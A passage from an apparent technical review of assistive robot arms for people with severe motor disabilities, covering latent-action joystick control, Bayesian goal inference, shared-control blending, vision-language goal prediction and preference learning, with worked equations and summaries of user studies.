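Both men still had to switch modes. Losey and colleagues tried to remove modes by training software on examples of the movements people need. A caregiver can guide the arm by hand through reaching, scooping and pouring, or the user can record examples with an ordinary joystick. The recordings pair each state $s$, such as the positions of the arm and the food, with the arm movement $a$ that followed.

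Two neural networks learn from these recordings. The encoder compresses each movement into a code $z$ with as many numbers as the joystick has axes. The decoder then has to rebuild the full movement from the code and the state:

$$a = \varphi(z, s)$$

The code $z$ is a latent action. After training, the encoder is no longer needed because the position of the stick supplies $z$, which the decoder turns into a movement of all seven joints.

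Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert a - \varphi(z, s) \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big]$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt movement is from the recorded one. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread the encoder gives each code, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. Without that term, pushing the stick slightly harder could produce a very different movement.

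Suppose a stick has only one axis, and the recordings show a fork coming straight down to the food and then tilting to scoop it up. High above the plate, the decoder might learn

$$\varphi(z, \text{high}) = (5z \text{ cm/s down},\ 0^\circ\text{/s tilt})$$

and at the food it might learn

$$\varphi(z, \text{at food}) = (0 \text{ cm/s down},\ 30z^\circ\text{/s tilt}).$$

Pushing the stick halfway, so that $z = 0.5$, lowers the fork at 2.5 centimetres a second when it is high up and tilts it at 15 degrees a second once it reaches the food. The user never changes modes because the state determines which motion the stick controls.

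In the same example, pulling the stick back when the fork is at the food makes $z$ negative, which tilts the fork back but does not lift it. A user who wanted to leave the food alone would be stuck there. Losey and colleagues therefore require that a good set of latent actions can move the arm from any recorded state to any other.

Most of the accuracy comes from using the state. In a simulation, one input axis controlled a five-joint arm that followed a wave-shaped path. Networks that ignored the state reproduced the movements about as badly as a simple linear method. Using the state cut the error to less than 4 percent of that level.

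Losey and colleagues then ran four studies with non-disabled people. In one, ten people steered a fork to a marshmallow of their choice and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. They were faster than people using ordinary modes with the best of several levels of software assistance, but the data for that comparison group came from an earlier experiment.

Another study is better evidence because the same eleven people used both methods. The software trained on less than seven minutes of examples, and then the participants made a mock apple pie with eggs, flour and an apple. They finished faster and used the joystick less with latent actions, even though ordinary control gave them two joysticks. They also found latent actions easier, but showed no clear preference for them.

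In one study, ten people used a robot arm to cut tofu and prepare a marshmallow dessert, with and without latent actions and with and without shared control (called "shared autonomy" in the paper). Shared control kept the fork closer to its target, while latent actions made it easier to change the fork's angle between stabbing and scooping. People were fastest with both. Another study, also with ten people, tested whether software could learn which way each person expected to push the stick.

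Two disabled men, aged 28 and 42, then tried the combined method. Both needed help with eating and had used assistive arms for two or three years. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they controlled the laboratory robot from home, using an on-screen joystick and live video. The dessert task took each of them more than five minutes with a version of their usual controls and less than two with the combined method. One said the new controls became "really, really intuitive" after a minute or two.

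These gains are large, and the participants were the people the method is meant for. But only the new method included shared control, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from latent actions. Video also made depth harder to judge, which may have hurt performance with the usual controls more than with the new method.

Latent actions can also prevent a user from switching goals partway through a movement. In simulations that combined them with shared control, some simulated users headed for one coffee cup and then decided they wanted the other. By then the software had assigned a high probability to the first cup, and no position of the stick would move the arm towards the second. Losey and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the decoder's training loss that favours keeping every goal within reach. Movements missing from the training data are a harder problem. For a new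 task, the researchers suggest going back to ordinary modes and adding the resulting movement to the training data, so the user still needs a way to switch modes.

### Learning which way to push

The man who came to find latent actions intuitive was at first unsure what the stick's directions meant. Training does not determine these meanings, because a decoder that lowers the fork when the user pushes forward fits the recordings just as well as one that lowers it when the user pulls back.

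In *Learning User-Preferred Mappings for Intuitive Robot Control*, Li, Losey and colleagues (2020) ask users how they expect the stick to control the robot. The robot makes a short movement, and the person shows which way they would have pushed the stick to get it. A small network then learns to convert the person's input $h$ into the code $z = f(h, s)$ that the decoder needs. This mapping can depend on the state $s$, since someone may expect "forward" to mean "reach" with an empty gripper and "pour" with a full cup.

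Nobody wants to answer hundreds of such questions, so the method fills in the gaps with three assumptions. A bigger push should cause a proportionally bigger movement. The same push should do much the same thing in nearby positions. And the opposite push should undo a movement. If $T(h, s)$ is the state that follows input $h$ in state $s$, this last assumption is

$$T(-h, T(h, s)) = s.$$

The software can check these assumptions on movements the user has never labelled. In simulations with 10 or 20 labelled movements, adding even one assumption made the learned mapping about twice as good.

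Ten volunteers then tested the method in the same experiment that Losey and colleagues report. They answered 7 questions before steering round an obstacle, 10 before pouring and 30 before a task that combined reaching and pouring. They performed better with the full method than with no adjustment or with their answers alone, and preferred it. With answers alone, some volunteers could not finish because no direction of the stick produced the movement they wanted.

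The volunteers were 24 years old on average and used a hand joystick. Answering thirty questions would be much more work for someone who uses a chin stick and tires quickly, and they might have to answer them again if their movement changed. The assumption about bigger pushes doesn't help someone who uses a switch, because a switch is either on or off. Still, asking people what they expect seems better than making every user learn the same arbitrary directions.

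### Flagging inputs with an uncertain meaning

A decoder always produces a movement, even for an input unlike anything in its training data. *Conformalized Teleoperation* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure of how far to trust that movement. Its decoder predicts a movement and a range that should contain what the user wanted. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives such ranges a known error rate, then corrects the range for the particular user.

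Suppose the decoder predicts that a joint should turn at 10 degrees a second, with a range from 8 to 12, but the user wanted 14. The range would have to be twice as wide to include 14. The software calculates this stretching factor for each example from the user, taking all seven joints together. If a factor of 1.5 would have been enough in 90 percent of the examples, the software stretches new ranges by 1.5, so 8 to 12 becomes 7 to 13.

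The correction continues as more examples arrive. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses that the designer will accept, say 0.1. The software adjusts its working value $\alpha_t$ after each example:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the movement the user wanted and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is 0.005. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which tends to widen the ranges. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel out one miss. Over a long enough run, the ranges miss about 10 percent of the time. When a range becomes very wide, the robot can alert the user or stop.

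The guarantee is limited in three ways. With these settings, the formula gives no useful limit on the error for about the first 180 examples, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real use is finite. Each update also requires someone to tell the software what the user really wanted. Finally, the 10 percent figure is an average over all inputs, so misses could be rare while the arm crosses the table and common near the face, where they matter most.

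Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simple navigation task and on reaching and cup-grasping with a Jaco arm. Without the correction, the decoder's ranges were often too narrow. The corrected ranges identified uncertain inputs, both where people in the training data had done the task in different ways and where their movements had been imprecise. But the method could not distinguish these two causes. If people prefer different ways of picking up a cup, the robot should ask this user which one they want. If the training movements were imprecise, asking would not make the robot's movement more precise, and the decoder would need better examples.

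## How the robot infers a goal and shares control

A user who pushes the joystick towards a table with two cups on it could want either cup. Most shared control software handles this in three steps. It starts from a list of candidate goals, usually the objects that a camera has found within reach. It gives each goal a probability and updates the probabilities after every input. Then it uses a rule to combine the user's command with one it has calculated itself.

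### Estimating the goal

The updates follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a goal $g$ and the inputs $h$ so far,

$$P(g \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(h \mid g')\,P(g')}$$

Here $P(g)$ is the prior, the probability of the goal before any input, and $P(h \mid g)$ is the probability that someone who wanted $g$ would give those inputs. The sum covers every goal on the list, so the resulting probabilities add up to one.

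Calculating $P(h \mid g)$ requires a model of how people steer. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, assume that people usually steer efficiently, so an input becomes exponentially less likely the more effort it wastes:

$$P(u \mid x, g) = \exp\big(V_g(x) - Q_g(x, u)\big)$$

$V_g(x)$ is the least effort needed to reach goal $g$ from state $x$, and $Q_g(x, u)$ is the least effort needed if the user first gives input $u$. The input therefore wastes $Q_g(x, u) - V_g(x)$ units of effort. Suppose a push to the right wastes 1.1 more units if the user wants the left cup than if they want the right cup. A user who wants the right cup is then about three times as likely to make that push as one who wants the left cup, because $e^{1.1}$ is about 3.

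If both cups start at 50 percent, one such push raises the probability that the user wants the right cup to 75 percent. A second raises it to 90 percent, or odds of 9 to 1. A noisier input channel, such as a muscle sensor that often misreads gestures, might favour the right cup by only 1.5 to 1 each time. The robot would then need six inputs to pass 90 percent.

| Inputs towards the right cup | Confidence at 3 to 1 | Confidence at 1.5 to 1 |
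|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 69% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 92% |

Six inputs is the best case, because it assumes that every input points the right way. On a channel that favours the right cup 1.5 to 1, about four in ten inputs point to the wrong cup, and each of those cancels a correct one. The robot therefore needs about 25 inputs on average before either cup passes 90 percent, compared with about three on the clearer channel. At one input a second, the user waits about 25 seconds for help instead of three.

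The software should infer the user's goal only from the user's inputs. If it also counted the arm's own movement as evidence, steering towards a cup would make it more confident that the user wanted that cup, even without any new input from the user. Javdani and colleagues therefore leave the robot's actions out of the calculation.

They also assume that the goal stays fixed. If someone changes their mind after four clear inputs, the odds already favor the old goal by 81 to 1, and the person needs to make six clear inputs toward the new goal before the software gives it a 90 percent probability.

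### Blending the two commands

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common rule for combining the commands, a weighted average known as linear policy blending:

$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,u_{\text{human}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{robot}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0 the user has full control, and when it is 1 the software does. Suppose the user pushes right at 4 centimetres a second, while the software's command for the right cup is 2 centimetres a second to the right and 6 forward. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the hand moves right and forward at 3 centimetres a second each. The user gets forward movement without switching modes.

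Designers can fix $\alpha$ or let it vary, usually so that it rises with the software's confidence in the goal. Some also change it when the arm gets close to an obstacle. Instead of blending, the software could control the tilt of the hand while the user controls its position, or it could take over completely at set points in a task.

Blending can fail even when both commands are sensible. If the user steers left around a vase and the software steers right, the average of the two commands sends the robot straight into it. Blending also usually starts only once the software is confident about the user's goal, and by then the user may have done most of the work.

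### Helping before the goal is certain

Some movements are useful whichever goal the user has in mind. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) introduced a method that looks for them, and Javdani and colleagues developed and tested it further. The software picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \sum_g P(g \mid h)\, C_g(a)$$

$C_g(a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then going on to goal $g$ in the best way.

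Suppose the two cups are 20 centimetres apart, the hand is 40 centimetres back from the point midway between them, and the robot tries to minimise the hand's distance from the intended cup. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead brings the hand 9.6 centimetres closer to each cup. Moving 10 centimetres towards the right cup brings it 10 centimetres closer to that cup but only 8.5 closer to the left one. If the cups are equally likely to be the goal, moving straight ahead is better, because moving towards the right cup brings the hand only about 9.2 centimetres closer to the goal on average. If the right cup is 90 percent likely, that average rises to about 9.8, so moving towards it is better. The robot can therefore help from the start and turn towards one cup as the evidence builds up. If the hand were exactly midway between the cups, no movement would bring it closer to both, so the robot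 would have to wait.

The full problem, in which the software also plans for what it will learn later, is too hard to solve exactly for a moving arm. Hindsight optimisation simplifies it by assuming the goal will become known at the next step. This makes the method fast enough to update 50 times a second, but it also means the robot never moves or asks a question just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user gives input continuously. This reasoning fits a joystick much better than a single switch that the user presses every eight seconds.

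A grasping study first compared hindsight optimisation with blending. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation they were faster and moved the sticks less, but felt less in control. They also tended to prefer blending, though with ten people this could be chance. One participant did not like "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some let the arm do most of the work and only corrected it, while others kept pushing against it.

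The second study was harder and closer to real use. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a two-axis joystick to steer a fork on a Kinova arm until it was above one of three bites of food. They tried direct control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, making five attempts with each method. The analysis covered 22 of the participants.

In this study the blending software had no confident prediction of the user's goal 69 percent of the time, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. By then users had turned the fork to point down, which was the hardest part. Blending was no better than direct control for success, speed or mode switches. Hindsight optimisation was better than both on all three measures, and eight users never switched modes while using it. This time users ranked hindsight optimisation above blending. Early help seems to matter most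 when the user would otherwise have to switch modes several times.

### A goal missing from the list

Now suppose that the user wants a phone that lies behind the right-hand cup, but the software has only the two cups on its list of goals. Every push towards the phone is also a push towards the right-hand cup, so the more the user steers, the higher the probability the software assigns to the wrong goal. That probability is 90 percent after two clear inputs and 99 percent after four.

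If the phone had been on the list with the same prior as each cup, the phone and the right cup would each have had a probability of 47 percent after two inputs, and the software would have had good reason to hold back.

The error can persist even when the user keeps pushing past the cup. Those pushes fit neither cup, but Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other. If an input is equally unlikely for both cups, their probabilities stay the same.

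*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) shows this happening on a real arm. The user was trying to open a drawer, but the robot had only a notepad and a roll of tape as possible goals. The notepad was next to the drawer, and the software inferred with high confidence that the user wanted it. The user kept steering towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling towards the notepad, and the arm got stuck.

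### Returning control on unfamiliar tasks

Their remedy, SARI, learns from the user's past use of the arm instead of relying on a list of goals, on the assumption that people repeat the tasks that matter to them. One neural network recognises the task from the user's recent inputs, and another predicts what this user would do next. A third estimates whether the current inputs resemble any in the recordings. To train it, the researchers distort the recorded movements to create examples of unfamiliar behaviour. The robot's share of control rises when the inputs are familiar and falls towards zero when they aren't. This addresses the problem with the phone, because the software now checks whether the inputs fit any known task well, not just which task they fit best.

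The check can still fail, so Jonnavittula and colleagues calculated how far wrong the arm could end up. Suppose the software pulls towards an old goal $g$ while the user steers towards a new goal $g^*$, and each command gets weaker as the arm nears its target. The arm settles at the position $s$ where the two commands cancel out:

$$\alpha\,(g - s) + (1 - \alpha)(g^* - s) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad |g^* - s| = \alpha\,|g^* - g|$$

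If the goals are 20 centimetres apart and the software's share is 0.6, the arm stops 12 centimetres short of what the user wants. Capping the share at 0.2 would reduce this to 4 centimetres, but the robot would then give very little help.

Errors are worst when the new goal is near a familiar one, such as a medicine bottle beside the usual cup, because the robot soon recognizes a distant goal as unfamiliar. According to the analysis, inconsistent recordings also make errors larger. This is a concern for people with tremor or spasms, whose recordings may vary so much that the robot fails to recognize a new task as new.

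Ten non-disabled people took part in the first study. When they reached for objects that the robot already knew, SARI saved about as much effort as Bayesian inference from a fixed list. The participants then taught the robot to reach for a cup and to open a drawer. After six repetitions, the robot performed much of both tasks and could still help with the earlier ones.

In the second study, ten other non-disabled people dropped a lemon into a pan, poured from a soup can and stirred with a spatula. The study compared SARI with CASA, an earlier method that also learns new tasks. The researchers capped the software's share of control at 0.6 so that users could always overrule it. When people tried a task that the robot had not learned, CASA's confidence stayed close to the cap, which slowed them down, while SARI mostly gave control back. Nine of the ten preferred SARI.

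The third study was a one-hour pilot with a disabled person who uses robot arms every day. They controlled the laboratory arm over a video link, using the joystick on their wheelchair. SARI helped more than CASA and opposed the user less. But the robot had already learned both tasks, so the pilot did not test whether it would return control to the user during a new task.

SARI may also be limited in how many tasks it can learn. In tests with a simulated user, its accuracy held steady with up to 20 places to reach for, but fell as the number of kitchen skills rose to eight, perhaps because skills such as pushing a bowl and stabbing a piece of fruit can start in much the same way.

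### Goals from vision-language models

With SARI, the user must still do a new task several times without help. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, could suggest a sensible goal the first time. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) used one such model to list what a user might plausibly do with the objects in view, and another to pick the most likely item on the list based on recent camera images of the moving robot.

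The software queries the model several times in parallel and proposes an action aloud only once enough of the answers agree. The user presses a key to accept or reject it. The user keeps steering while the queries run, so slow answers do not delay the task. But agreement is an imperfect check, because several runs of one model can easily make the same mistake.

The models use common-sense knowledge about objects. If a user moves a jar of pasta past a laptop towards a cooking pot, they almost certainly want to pour the pasta into the pot, even though the jar may be nearer the laptop. In one test, software that relied on distance selected pouring the pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to the box.

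Thirteen able-bodied people used CASPER and three other methods to control a mobile robot through three tasks, each with two to five steps. One of the other methods inferred the goal from how close each object was, and another used Bayes' rule. These two methods could select only an object, so the researchers used CASPER to select the action.

| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
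| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| No assistance | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Bayes' rule | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| Closeness to the goal | 40.3% | 248.0 s |

Both rival methods did much worse than no assistance, so a robot that guesses the user's goal badly can hinder even people with full use of their hands. After using the Bayesian method, one participant asked whether the robot would "accelerate towards me and hit me".

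CASPER's goals are limited by the robot's eight skills, such as picking up, pouring and pressing a button, although the model can name any object it recognises. CASPER also can't represent how the user wants something done. Some participants said that it had understood them correctly but then failed to carry out the action.

The current action may not reveal the operator's goal. Someone who grasps an apple could be about to put it on a plate or hand it to a guest. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to infer both the action and its purpose, which they call the mission, from a few images of the robot under the operator's control. Their data came from 6,600 recordings of robots, with labels for 13,653 actions and 9,702 missions.

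The researchers scored each guess by how close its meaning was to the correct description, with 1 as a perfect match. Their model scored 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions. GPT-4o scored 0.563 and 0.470, and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.581 and 0.554. Their model's scores fell to 0.726 for actions and 0.717 for missions when the labels were absent from its training data.

The researchers then used these guesses about the operator's mission on a real arm. Once the operator approved a guess, the software passed it as an instruction to a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into arm movements. Across five tasks with five trials each, operators spent 34.6 percent less time steering than with GPT-4o's guesses and 39.8 percent less than with GPT-5.6 Luna's. Each guess took about 0.7 seconds, compared with 2 to 3.5 seconds for the GPT models.

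Operators steered with a glove that tracked their hand movements, which people with severe motor disabilities could not use. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that their model gives no reliable measure of its confidence. Designers therefore can't rely on that confidence to set $\alpha$, and the operator has to catch mistakes by withholding approval.

### Asking the user to step in

Vision-language-action models often interpret a task correctly but fail at the grasp. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tells the user when to take over. The user says what they want, and an unmodified vision-language-action model moves the arm towards the object. A small detector uses images from a camera on the robot's wrist to detect when its hand is about to interact with something. If the model is also about to open or close the gripper, the system holds the gripper still.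 A message on the screen and a vibration in the joystick then prompt the user to finish the grasp or release. The user can also step in at any other time.

While the user steers, Assistron replaces linear blending with a method that treats the joystick command $u$ as evidence about the intended movement $a$:

$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a)$$

The action model supplies $p(a)$, which assigns higher probability to more plausible movements. If the arm could plausibly pass a vase on either side, the user's push to the left makes the left-hand route more probable. Linear blending could instead average the user's command with the robot's and drive the arm into the vase. When only one route is plausible, the two methods can give the same result. In a test of putting a grape in a drawer, the arm took a shorter path when it used $p(a)$ than with linear blending or direct control.

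In the main study, 17 able-bodied beginners had seven minutes to tidy a table in five steps, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. The action model alone completed 13.7 percent of the steps, while users completed 91.3 percent with Assistron and 96.3 percent with an ordinary joystick. Assistron was also slightly slower than the joystick, at 324.5 seconds against 305.9, but it took less effort. Users had to steer or speak for only 56.5 percent of the time, and found the task less demanding mentally and physically. However, they rated Assistron lower than the joystick for trust and for doing what they wanted.

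People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time, which is encouraging for users with weaker signals. But Assistron hands control back to the user for the grasp, which needs the most precision. Someone using a chin stick might welcome the rest between grasps but still find the grasps too hard. They would also need to speak clearly, an ability many people with ALS lose.

In *Adaptor*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) address imprecise steering directly. They added random errors to recorded movements and trained an action model to recover the intended movement. The operator demonstrates part of the task, and the robot then completes it alone. Eleven healthy people used it for six tasks on three kinds of robot, one of them simulated, after 30, 60 or 120 minutes of practice. The comparison assistant in the table refines the operator's movements as they steer.

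| Success rate after practice of | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 38% | 62% | 83% |
| Rival assistant | 49% | 71% | 87% |
| Adaptor | 83% | 90% | 95% |

Adaptor helped beginners most. But a healthy beginner's mistakes with a hand controller differ from those of someone with spasms, and random errors may not imitate either well. Participants rated Adaptor best on everything except how safe it felt, probably because they could not intervene once the robot had started to move by itself.

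### Help with brain signals

Brain signals recorded through the scalp are among the noisiest that a person can use to control a robotic arm. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance with four people wearing electrode caps. Three had no motor impairment and one was paralysed from the waist down. In the first task, they moved a cursor to one of eight targets on a screen and held it there for half a second. With assistance, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the rate he managed alone.

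In the second task, participants directed a robot arm to move four blocks to assigned positions on a table, while the software used camera images to help infer what they intended. The paralysed participant finished in about six and a half minutes with this assistance and could not finish without it.

Help that makes an impossible task possible has a large effect, even in one person. But this person's paralysis did not affect his arms, so he did not have a severe motor disability in the sense used here. Brain signals for arm movement may be different in someone who has not moved their arms for years.

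### Finishing a task the user did not choose

The weaker the user's signal, the more of the task the software has to do, so a capable assistant might follow its own predictions instead of the signal. Assigning targets helps rule this out, because an assistant that ignored the brain signals and moved the cursor to one of the eight targets at random would be right only an eighth of the time. The blocks and their destinations also varied at random, so the software could not have succeeded by repeating a fixed routine.

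The feeding study by Javdani and colleagues is a better test because people chose for themselves. Except under full autonomy, they said aloud which bite they wanted before each attempt, and only that bite counted as a success. Hindsight optimisation gave more help than blending and more often got people the bite they had named. Strong assistance did not override the user's choice when the robot had a complete list of three goals and the user had a working joystick.

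Under full autonomy, the software picked the bite. One participant called it the fastest and easiest method but said it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". Hindsight optimisation had a milder version of the same fault. When the camera gave the wrong position for the food, the software kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot as the user tried to correct it.

At home, the software could also use the user's habits. If the user has taken the left cup nine times out of ten, the software assigns it a 90 percent probability before the user gives any input. If its threshold for acting is also 90 percent, it will fetch the left cup immediately. A user who wanted the right cup today would need to give four clear inputs, or at least eleven noisy ones, before the software would fetch that one instead.

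The model that Jia and colleagues trained scored 0.776 for both action and mission at the very start of an action, using one moment's images and a list of what the robot had already done. Near the end of the action, its scores were only about 0.08 higher. Most of its success therefore came from patterns in what people usually do in such a scene, which are useful unless someone wants something unusual.

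In the SARI studies, a wrong guess mostly delayed people or left the arm stuck, and did not lead the robot to finish a different task. But those people had joysticks and could resist the robot's movements. Assistron's formula shows why a person with weak signals might not be able to. In it, Song and colleagues include a setting for how uncertain the user's command is, and the higher it is, the more the arm follows the action model. A designer who set it accurately for someone with a very noisy channel would give that person the least control.

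Asking for confirmation, as CASPER does, is the most direct protection. If one proposal in ten is wrong and the user accidentally accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones, the robot starts the wrong task about once in 200 proposals, compared with once in ten without confirmation. The user has to give one reliable yes or no for each step, which is usually possible even with a single switch. If the software treats silence as a yes, users who cannot answer in time lose this protection.

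## Learning preferences from answers and spoken feedback

Once the robot knows the user wants the cup, it must still decide how fast to bring it, which side to approach from, how far away to stop and whether to announce itself. It can ask the user, but someone who can give only one reliable signal every few seconds cannot answer many questions, and someone who tires easily may answer the later ones badly.

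### What there is to learn

*A Taxonomy of Preferences for Physically Assistive Robots* (Canal, Alenyà and Torras) divides preferences into two groups. Decision-making preferences determine what the robot does next, such as whether it announces each movement and which arm it puts into a sleeve first. Configuration preferences determine how it carries out an action, including its speed, distance, timing and force.

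Many preferences also depend on the time of day, the room or who else is there. The taxonomy's fictional user, Aunt Mery, is 80 and recovering from a broken right arm. She generally likes medium speed but wants to eat slowly in the morning. While a shoe is put on, she can hold her foot up for thirty seconds if she is alone and for a minute if a relative is helping. A general preference applies to every task unless she states a different one for a particular task, so she doesn't have to repeat herself.

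The taxonomy treats physical limits as preferences too, so someone who cannot move their right arm "prefers" not to use it. This is risky for people with severe motor disabilities, because software may trade one preference off against another. Canal and colleagues deliberately exclude only safety, arguing that the robot must be safe for everyone and that users should not be able to change the safety level.

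The same researchers later tested whether people notice when a robot follows their preferences. In *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021), thirty able-bodied adults answered three short questions before a robot fed them with an empty spoon, put a shoe on them or helped them into a jacket. The questions covered the robot's speed, how often it should speak, and one detail specific to the task, such as how close the spoon should come. The robot did each task twice. For two of the tasks, it followed the person's choices in one run and deliberately different ones in the other. For the third, it ignored the person's choices both times.

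Participants answered correctly in 72 percent of cases, either by identifying the run that had used their preferences or by saying they could not tell when neither had. Guessing among the three answers would have been right 33 percent of the time. Participants also found the task more pleasant when the robot followed their choices. But the study compared those choices with settings they had rejected, so it does not show how much better a personalised robot is than one with sensible defaults.

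### From choices to a reward function

One person's "slow" is another person's "medium", so many researchers show people two robot movements and ask which they prefer. The standard way to interpret the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that someone chooses option A over option B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

$R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the rewards of options A and B for this person. If they are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either option. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person chooses A 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent. Under this model, people sometimes pick the option they like less, mostly when the two rewards are close.

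The reward is usually a weighted sum, $R = w \cdot \phi$, where $\phi$ lists features of the movement and $w$ holds the user's weights. Suppose speed scores from 0 for slow to 2 for fast, and distance from 0 for near to 2 for far. A user who cares only about speed might have the weights $(1, 0)$, and one who cares only about keeping the robot at a distance might have $(0, 1)$. Given a choice between a fast robot that comes near and a slow one that stays far, the first user picks the fast one 88 percent of the time and the second picks it 12 percent of the time.

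If the software starts by treating these two users as equally likely and the person picks the fast robot, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the person is like the first user to 88 percent. A second such choice raises it to 98 percent. Real software makes the same calculation over a large sample of possible weights. It can also learn from rankings of three or more options by treating each ranking as a choice of the best option, then the best of those left, and so on.

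### Five questions or 153

*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, from the University of Pittsburgh, needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair of its robot's 18 configurations ($18 \times 17 / 2$).

In principle, far fewer could be enough. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that a comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit of information. Identifying one of 18 configurations takes $\log_2 18 \approx 4.2$ bits, so five perfect answers could suffice. They compare this kind of search to an eye test, in which the doctor finds one prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times.

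The eye test works because the doctor knows how the lenses relate to each other. Suppose the 18 configurations were speeds in order, and the user liked each one less the further it was from their favourite. Asking whether the ninth or the tenth is better would show which half contains the favourite, and four more such questions would find it. Without such information about how the options are related, each comparison rules out only the loser, so finding the best of 18 takes 17 comparisons even if every answer is right. If the user's choices do not fit any ranking, the software has to ask about all 153 pairs.

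Even occasional wrong answers make the search unreliable. If each answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, all five are right only 59 percent of the time. Asking each question three times and using the majority answer raises this to 87 percent, but takes 15 questions. Repetition helps little when the user can't feel the difference between the ninth speed and the tenth. Late presses on a scanning switch will add errors unrelated to preference.

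A person's preference for one robot setting can depend on another setting. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* gives the example of someone who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles them. A reward function that sums separate scores for speed and silence would rank the fast, silent robot first. A designer can add a term for the combination, but that creates another weight to learn.

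Some people also have circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. No reward function can represent these, because $R(A)$ would have to be greater than itself. Label ranking, which the Pittsburgh researchers used for their comparisons, treats every pair as a separate question, so it can record circular preferences but needs many answers.

### Questions that people can answer

Active methods use the answers so far to choose the next question. One popular approach picks the question expected to rule out the most candidate weights. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that such questions can be too hard to answer. A robot that could move at 0 to 10 metres a second might ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would split the range in half, but nobody could give it reliably. The paper also proves that, by this approach's own measure,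 no question scores higher than one that shows the user two identical movements.

Their alternative is to choose the question with the greatest information gain:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the software's uncertainty about the user's answer. The second is the user's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights they might have. For a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres a second, both terms are about 1 bit, so the gain is almost zero. For the choice between the fast, near robot and the slow, far one, the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.53, so the gain is 0.47. At that rate, finding the best of 18 configurations would take about nine questions.

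Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the software stops asking when no remaining question is useful enough to outweigh its penalty. A designer could set a high penalty for someone who answers with a single switch. In their tests, people found these questions easier to answer, and the software learned faster.

Choosing good questions takes computing time, and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that the user has to wait while the software works out what to ask next. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) points out that people also use a robot's questions to infer what it has learned, and that questions chosen purely for efficient learning often confuse them.

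*Improving through Interaction* explains one source of this confusion. As the software gets closer to the user's true preference, the most informative options are those it scores equally. These tend to be mediocre, so the user sees no improvement even though the estimate is getting better. A search method called CMA-ES draws options from a distribution and shifts it towards the ones the user ranks highly. Its options do improve from round to round, but they look so alike that people struggle to rank them.

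The paper's own method, CMA-ES-IG, tries to make the options both better and easier to tell apart:

1. Draw many candidate movements from the cloud.
2. Sort them into as many groups as there are options to show, and show the user the centre of each group.
3. Use the user's ranking to update the estimated weights and to shift the cloud.

In simulations, CMA-ES-IG offered better options than either of the other two methods, regardless of the number of features. It estimated the weights more accurately than information gain with 16 or 32 features, but less accurately with 4 or 8. With 32 features, it chose its options in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds. A robot that needs to learn only speed, distance and how often to speak has few features, so CMA-ES-IG would mostly improve the experience of teaching it and might make the estimated weights slightly less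 accurate.

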